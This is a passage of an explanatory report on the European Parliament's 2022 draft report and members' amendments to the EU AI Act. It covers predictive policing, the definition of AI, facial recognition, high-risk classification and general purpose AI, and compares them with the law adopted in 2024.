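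The wording had other problems. A recital refers to police and those acting for them, but the article has no such limit, so it might have banned a bank from scoring its customers for fraud. The co-rapporteurs also deleted the old high-risk entries, including one for tools that estimate a person's risk of becoming a victim of crime, but the new ban does not mention victims.

Other members would not necessarily support even the limited ban. In October 2021 the Parliament had approved a report opposing the use of AI to predict criminal behaviour, but two weeks later it voted to widen the mandate of Europol, the EU's police agency, which would help it develop AI tools.

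### Reactions

The digital rights groups were mostly pleased with the draft but wanted it to go further. *A Milestone in the AI Act negotiations*, by the Berlin organisation AlgorithmWatch, praised the new duties for those who deploy AI, especially the duty to inform the people affected. Chander thought the right to complain filled an important gap, but wanted private companies, as well as public authorities, to register their high-risk systems. Access Now also wanted a ban on emotion recognition. On 4 May several of these groups published a joint assessment, EDRi's *Civil society reacts to European Parliament AI Act draft Report* (2022), which compared the draft with nine recommendations that 123 organisations had signed in November 2021.

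Critics who already found the proposal too broad had more to object to in the draft. The co-rapporteurs widened the definition of a safety component to cover security functions and parts whose failure endangers fundamental rights. That would probably have brought in more of the everyday products that the Center for Data Innovation wanted to keep out of the high-risk class. The co-rapporteurs also refused to exempt general purpose AI, although BSA and its allies had asked for an exemption in September.

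Benifei and Tudorache anticipated the criticism, saying that listing a system as high-risk does not count against it and that meeting the requirements would make it "more likely to be successful on the European market". They offered no evidence for this. They did make some changes for industry, such as letting a provider and a user agree by contract that the user is responsible for data only the user holds. The charge of excessive breadth seems strongest against the entry on AI authors, because the harm from a machine-written novel is hard to compare with the harm from being wrongly refused life insurance.

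### What survived

The final law includes the policing ban, but only for predictions based *solely* on profiling or personality traits. The software could lawfully score the man in the first case if it also used other evidence, and it would then be high-risk. The neighbourhood forecast remains outside the ban. Fair Trials titled its response *Partial ban on ‘predictive’ policing and crime prediction systems*.

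The other main changes had mixed fortunes.

| Draft report, April 2022 | Law as adopted in 2024 |
| --- | --- |
| No credit-scoring exception for small providers | Same, but with an exception for detecting fraud |
| Health and life insurance, emergency triage and influencing voters are high-risk | Same |
| Counting ballots is high-risk | Not on the list |
| AI-written text and deepfakes are high-risk | Disclosure duties only |
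| Public authorities register their use of high-risk systems | Same, but police and migration entries are not public |
| Users tell people about high-risk systems that help decide about them | Same |
| Right to complain, with deadlines for the authority | Right to complain, without those deadlines |
| Commission can take over cross-border cases | Commission enforces the rules for general-purpose models |
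| No special permission to use sensitive data against bias | Permission, under stricter conditions than in 2021 |
| No emergency exemption from conformity checks | Exemption, including France's rule for the police |

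## The amendments tabled in June 2022

After the committees discussed the draft report on 11 May, other members tabled about 3,000 amendments. The co-rapporteurs and the political groups then needed almost eleven months to merge these into a text that the committees could vote on.

### What an amendment is

An amendment changes one provision of the Commission's proposal, such as an article, a point in a list, or a recital that explains the law. Members amended the Commission's text, not the draft report, and Benifei and Tudorache's 309 changes were the first 309 amendments in the series. Full and substitute members of either committee could table amendments, alone or together. Other members of the Parliament needed one of them to co-sign.

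The legal affairs committee's amendments of March 2022, which the European Parliament printed in the usual way, have the number, the authors and the provision at the top. Below are two columns, with the Commission's text on the left and the proposed text on the right. (Parltrack, a website that lists amendments by member, runs the columns together, so replacing "user" with "deployer" comes out as "usdeployer".)

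A committee cannot sensibly vote on thousands of amendments one by one, so for each provision the rapporteurs negotiate a compromise amendment with a representative of each of the other political groups. The committee votes on the compromise first, and if it passes, the amendments it replaces fall without a vote. Members therefore have good reason to bargain, since an amendment left out of the compromise is unlikely to pass afterwards.

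### The deadline and the count

The deadline for amendments was originally 18 May. At the meeting on 11 May the committee chairs moved it to 1 June and planned a discussion for 30 June, Table.Media reported. A few days later *Highlights from the Past Week*, published by the German internet industry association eco, cited a POLITICO report of a further delay to 10 June. The amendments are dated 13 June, the following Monday, which makes 10 June the more likely deadline. However, the secretariat may have needed the extra days to process amendments submitted by 1 June, and Table.Media still gave 1 June as the deadline in a report on 21 June.

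Table.Media put the number of amendments at more than 3,300, but Agence Europe wrote that the committees debated "some 3,000" on 30 June. The higher figure probably includes the amendments in the draft report. The members' amendments start at number 310, so if the last number was a little over 3,300, the members tabled a little over 3,000.

The amendments fill nine documents, numbered PE732.802, PE732.836 to PE732.841, PE732.843 and PE732.844, according to the European Parliament's Swedish minutes of the discussion, *Protokoll från sammanträdet den 30 juni 2022* (2022).

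The number of amendments is a poor measure of how much members disagreed. The Parltrack page for Svenja Hahn, a German member of the liberal Renew group, lists 22 amendments that delete the exceptions to the ban on live facial recognition by police, along with the rules for using them. They come in near-identical pairs, probably because she signed two versions with different colleagues. Hahn used another eight amendments to delete a list of eight product laws, one law at a time, because she wanted to replace the list with a reference to an annex. Axel Voss, a German member of the centre-right European People's Party (EPP), did the same with eight of his own.

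Some duplicate amendments show agreement. Hahn and Voss both tabled the change from "user" to "deployer", as did a Green member in the transport committee, and the final law uses "deployer". Other amendments look alike but differ in substance. Two of Hahn's exclude identity verification from the rules on remote identification, but only one of them requires the person's prior consent.

Adding up members' individual totals would not work either, because an amendment with several authors appears on each author's list and the lists mix committees. Parltrack's *Activities of Axel VOSS related to 2021/0106(COD)* lists 491 amendments. Even the co-rapporteurs tabled further amendments as ordinary members. Parltrack's *Activities of Brando BENIFEI related to 2021/0106(COD)* lists 254, and its page for Tudorache lists 361.

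### Five versions of one definition

The definition of an AI system determines what the law covers. The Commission had defined an AI system as software that is developed with techniques listed in Annex I and can produce outputs such as predictions or decisions for human-defined objectives. Tudorache told the committees on 11 May that a narrow definition would leave gaps. Voss wanted to concentrate on "autonomous systems", and Deirdre Clune, an Irish EPP member, passed on complaints from industry and academics that the definitions were hard to interpret, as Agence Europe reported.

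Voss and Hahn tabled their versions in the lead committees. Parltrack also lists amendments to the same provision by Nicola Beer and Eva Maydell (*Activities of Eva MAYDELL related to 2021/0106(COD)*) in the industry committee, and by Alviina Alametsä (*Activities of Alviina ALAMETSÄ related to 2021/0106(COD)*) in the transport committee.

| Member and group | Committee and number | Change to the Commission's definition |
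| --- | --- | --- |
| Voss, EPP | IMCO-LIBE, 906 | A "machine-based system" that perceives its environment, builds a model from data and uses it to produce options; no list of techniques |
| Hahn, Renew | IMCO-LIBE, 912 | Adds "varying levels of autonomy" and seems to make the list of techniques merely illustrative |
| Beer, Renew | ITRE, 274 | A "machine-based system"; no list of techniques |
| Maydell, EPP | ITRE, 275 | Keeps the list but requires "some degree of autonomy" |
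| Alametsä, Greens/EFA | TRAN, 129 | Keeps the list; humans need not have defined the objectives |

Suppose the CV-screening firm uses only logistic regression, a standard statistical method. It fits a formula to an employer's past hiring decisions and uses that formula to score each new applicant. The Commission's definition covers this tool, because Annex I includes statistical approaches. Hahn's, Beer's and Alametsä's versions would cover it too.

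Under Maydell's version, the firm could argue that a fixed formula has no autonomy. Voss's version is harder to apply. The tool seems to meet his definition because it builds a model from data and uses it to make predictions, but his amendment to the accompanying recital names logistic regression as one of the classic methods from which the law should distinguish AI. A recital only guides the interpretation of an article, so a court might have had to decide whether the definition covered the tool. An applicant rejected because of her sex suffers the same harm whether the tool uses a formula or a language model.

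The social democrat (S&D) Juan Fernando López Aguilar, who chaired LIBE, instead wanted the recital to describe AI by its ability to "perceive, reason and act", according to Parltrack's *279 Amendments of Juan Fernando LÓPEZ AGUILAR related to 2021/0106(COD)*. Versions also differed within groups, as Voss and Maydell were both in the EPP and Hahn and Beer were both in Renew.

### Facial recognition in public

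The co-rapporteurs had left live facial recognition out of the draft report, so members contested it in the amendments. Several S&D members had announced on 11 May that they would propose a ban on biometric recognition in public spaces. Hahn also wanted to remove every exception for the police. In the transport committee, Alametsä proposed deleting the exception for terrorist attacks and threats to life.

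Voss instead proposed widening the exceptions. He extended the exception for threats to cover critical infrastructure and health, and seems to have dropped the condition that a threat be imminent. His amendments would also have let police look for any person relevant to certain criminal investigations, which would include witnesses, whereas the Commission had allowed searches only for perpetrators and suspects. Like France in its April paper, he added further offences with a maximum sentence of at least five years. But he tightened the rule for emergencies, so that police who began using the technology without authorisation would have to request it without undue delay and stop at once if refused.

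Hahn proposed a separate ban on using AI to monitor private messages, including any measure that would undermine end-to-end encryption. In May, the Commission had presented a law against online child abuse material that would require messaging services to search for it. Her amendment would have stopped companies from using AI to do so.

### Which uses are high-risk

The co-rapporteurs had lengthened the high-risk list. Voss and Hahn mostly left aside the dispute over individual entries and proposed that being on the list should no longer be enough to make a system high-risk.

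Under Voss's amendment 1436, a listed system would be high-risk only if it made "a final decision" that put someone's health, safety or fundamental rights significantly at risk. A CV-screening tool that ranks applicants for a human recruiter would be exempt from the requirements, even if the recruiter reads only the first ten names. Voss also wanted to exempt systems that businesses use among themselves and that do not directly affect people.

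Hahn's amendments 1437 and 1456 would have had the provider assess its own system. The provider would list the possible harms, estimate how likely and severe they were, and name the benefits. The high-risk requirements would apply only if significant harm was likely, and then in proportion to the risk. Hahn defined significant harm as harm of exceptional severity, but one of her examples was harm to a person who depends on the outcome, which arguably describes a job applicant. The weakness of this approach is that the company selling the system would decide whether it met the definition.

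These amendments would have removed paperwork for many harmless systems, and the complaint that the list was too broad had some merit. But they would also have moved the hardest judgement in the law to the party that would gain most from a lenient answer.

Members on the left tried to widen what the law protects. Birgit Sippel of the S&D group rewrote the first recital, according to Parltrack's *441 Amendments of Birgit SIPPEL related to 2021/0106(COD)*. The Commission's version gives the functioning of the internal market as the law's purpose, while hers begins with a high level of protection for fundamental rights, health, safety and the environment.

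### General purpose AI and enforcement

Tudorache had assured the committees on 11 May that providers of general purpose systems "need not worry" and would bear no regulatory burden. Two days later, France proposed applying several of the requirements for high-risk systems to these providers. In June, Voss and Hahn both proposed duties for them too, although neither was eager to regulate.

Like the Slovenian text, Hahn's Article 3a (amendment 1129) treats whoever adapts a general purpose system to a specific purpose as the provider. But the original developer would have to comply with Article 15, on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, "at all times", and give the new provider the information it needs, without having to reveal trade secrets. FLI's Max Tegmark had asked for Article 15 as a minimum at the March hearing. This would have been a limited improvement for the CV-screening firm.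 The developer would have had to provide a robust model and some information, but the firm would still have had to check for bias in training data it could not see.

Voss was vaguer, proposing a recital that called for "proportionate and tailored requirements" before a general purpose system goes on sale, and for cooperation with whoever adapts it. Both members defined these systems by what they can do, as FLI had.

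On enforcement, Hahn proposed making the European Artificial Intelligence Board an EU body with its own legal personality. The Commission had planned it as an advisory group of national authorities. Voss also wanted an independent board, along with a new expert group from business, academia and civil society that would meet with the board every quarter. He also proposed barring companies from shifting fines or litigation costs to others by contract, which would have protected small firms from large suppliers that can usually dictate the terms.

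### The other committees

Five other committees gave opinions. JURI, ITRE and CULT were associated committees, so their opinions carried more weight than those of ENVI (environment and public health) and TRAN (transport and tourism). Susana Solís Pérez (Renew) was rapporteur for ENVI, Marcel Kolaja (Greens) for CULT and Josianne Cutajar (S&D) for TRAN.

Maydell's *Draft opinion of the Committee on Industry, Research and Energy* (European Parliament, 2022) gave larger roles to the expert group and the Board, and in her own amendments she asked for guidelines to help companies interpret key concepts. In the transport committee, Alametsä proposed that the law protect the environment as well as health, safety and fundamental rights. She also wanted protection for transport workers whom platforms manage by algorithm, and a right to object to decisions that rely heavily on AI. The committee did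 not have to adopt her proposals.

At least three of the five opinions came too late to influence what members tabled in June. ITRE's is dated 14 June, a day after the members' amendments, TRAN's is dated 12 July, and the European Parliament's *Opinion of the Committee on Legal Affairs* (2022) is dated 12 September. But the lead committees had already heard some of the arguments. Voss was JURI's rapporteur and a substitute member of LIBE, and he spoke for each in turn on 30 June.

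### From amendments to a position

On 5 July, the law firm Simmons & Simmons still expected the Parliament to finish in the autumn, but warned of a possible delay (*EU AI Act*, 2022). Luca Bertuzzi of Euractiv had suggested in May that the plenary vote might slip to 2023, which it did. The committees considered compromise amendments for 46 minutes on 26 October, according to the European Parliament's *Minutes Meeting of Wednesday 26 October 2022* (2022). They voted in May 2023, and the full Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023, just over a year after the date on the members' amendments.

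Some of the amendments were easy to merge. Voss (amendment 310) and Hahn and Tudorache (amendment 311) had all proposed mentioning the European Central Bank's opinion in the preamble. This became Amendment 1 in the text that the European Parliament adopted.

The new definition of AI combined parts of several versions. It covered a "machine-based system" designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy that could produce predictions, recommendations or decisions for explicit or implicit objectives. It dropped the Annex I list, as Voss and Beer wanted, and the requirement that humans define the objectives, as Alametsä wanted. None of them can take sole credit, since much of the wording came from the OECD, whose definition Voss had largely copied. A recital still distinguished AI from simpler software but no longer named logistic regression, so it remained unclear whether the firm's formula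 counted as AI.

The Parliament sided with those who wanted to ban live facial recognition in public places without exceptions. Voss and Hahn got much of what they wanted on the high-risk list, because a listed system would be high-risk only if it posed a significant risk of harm. But a provider that thought its system posed no such risk would have to notify the national authority, which could object. The Parliament also called for an independent AI Office with legal personality, and for separate duties on the developers of foundation models, the large models behind tools such as ChatGPT. OpenAI had released ChatGPT five months after members tabled their amendments.
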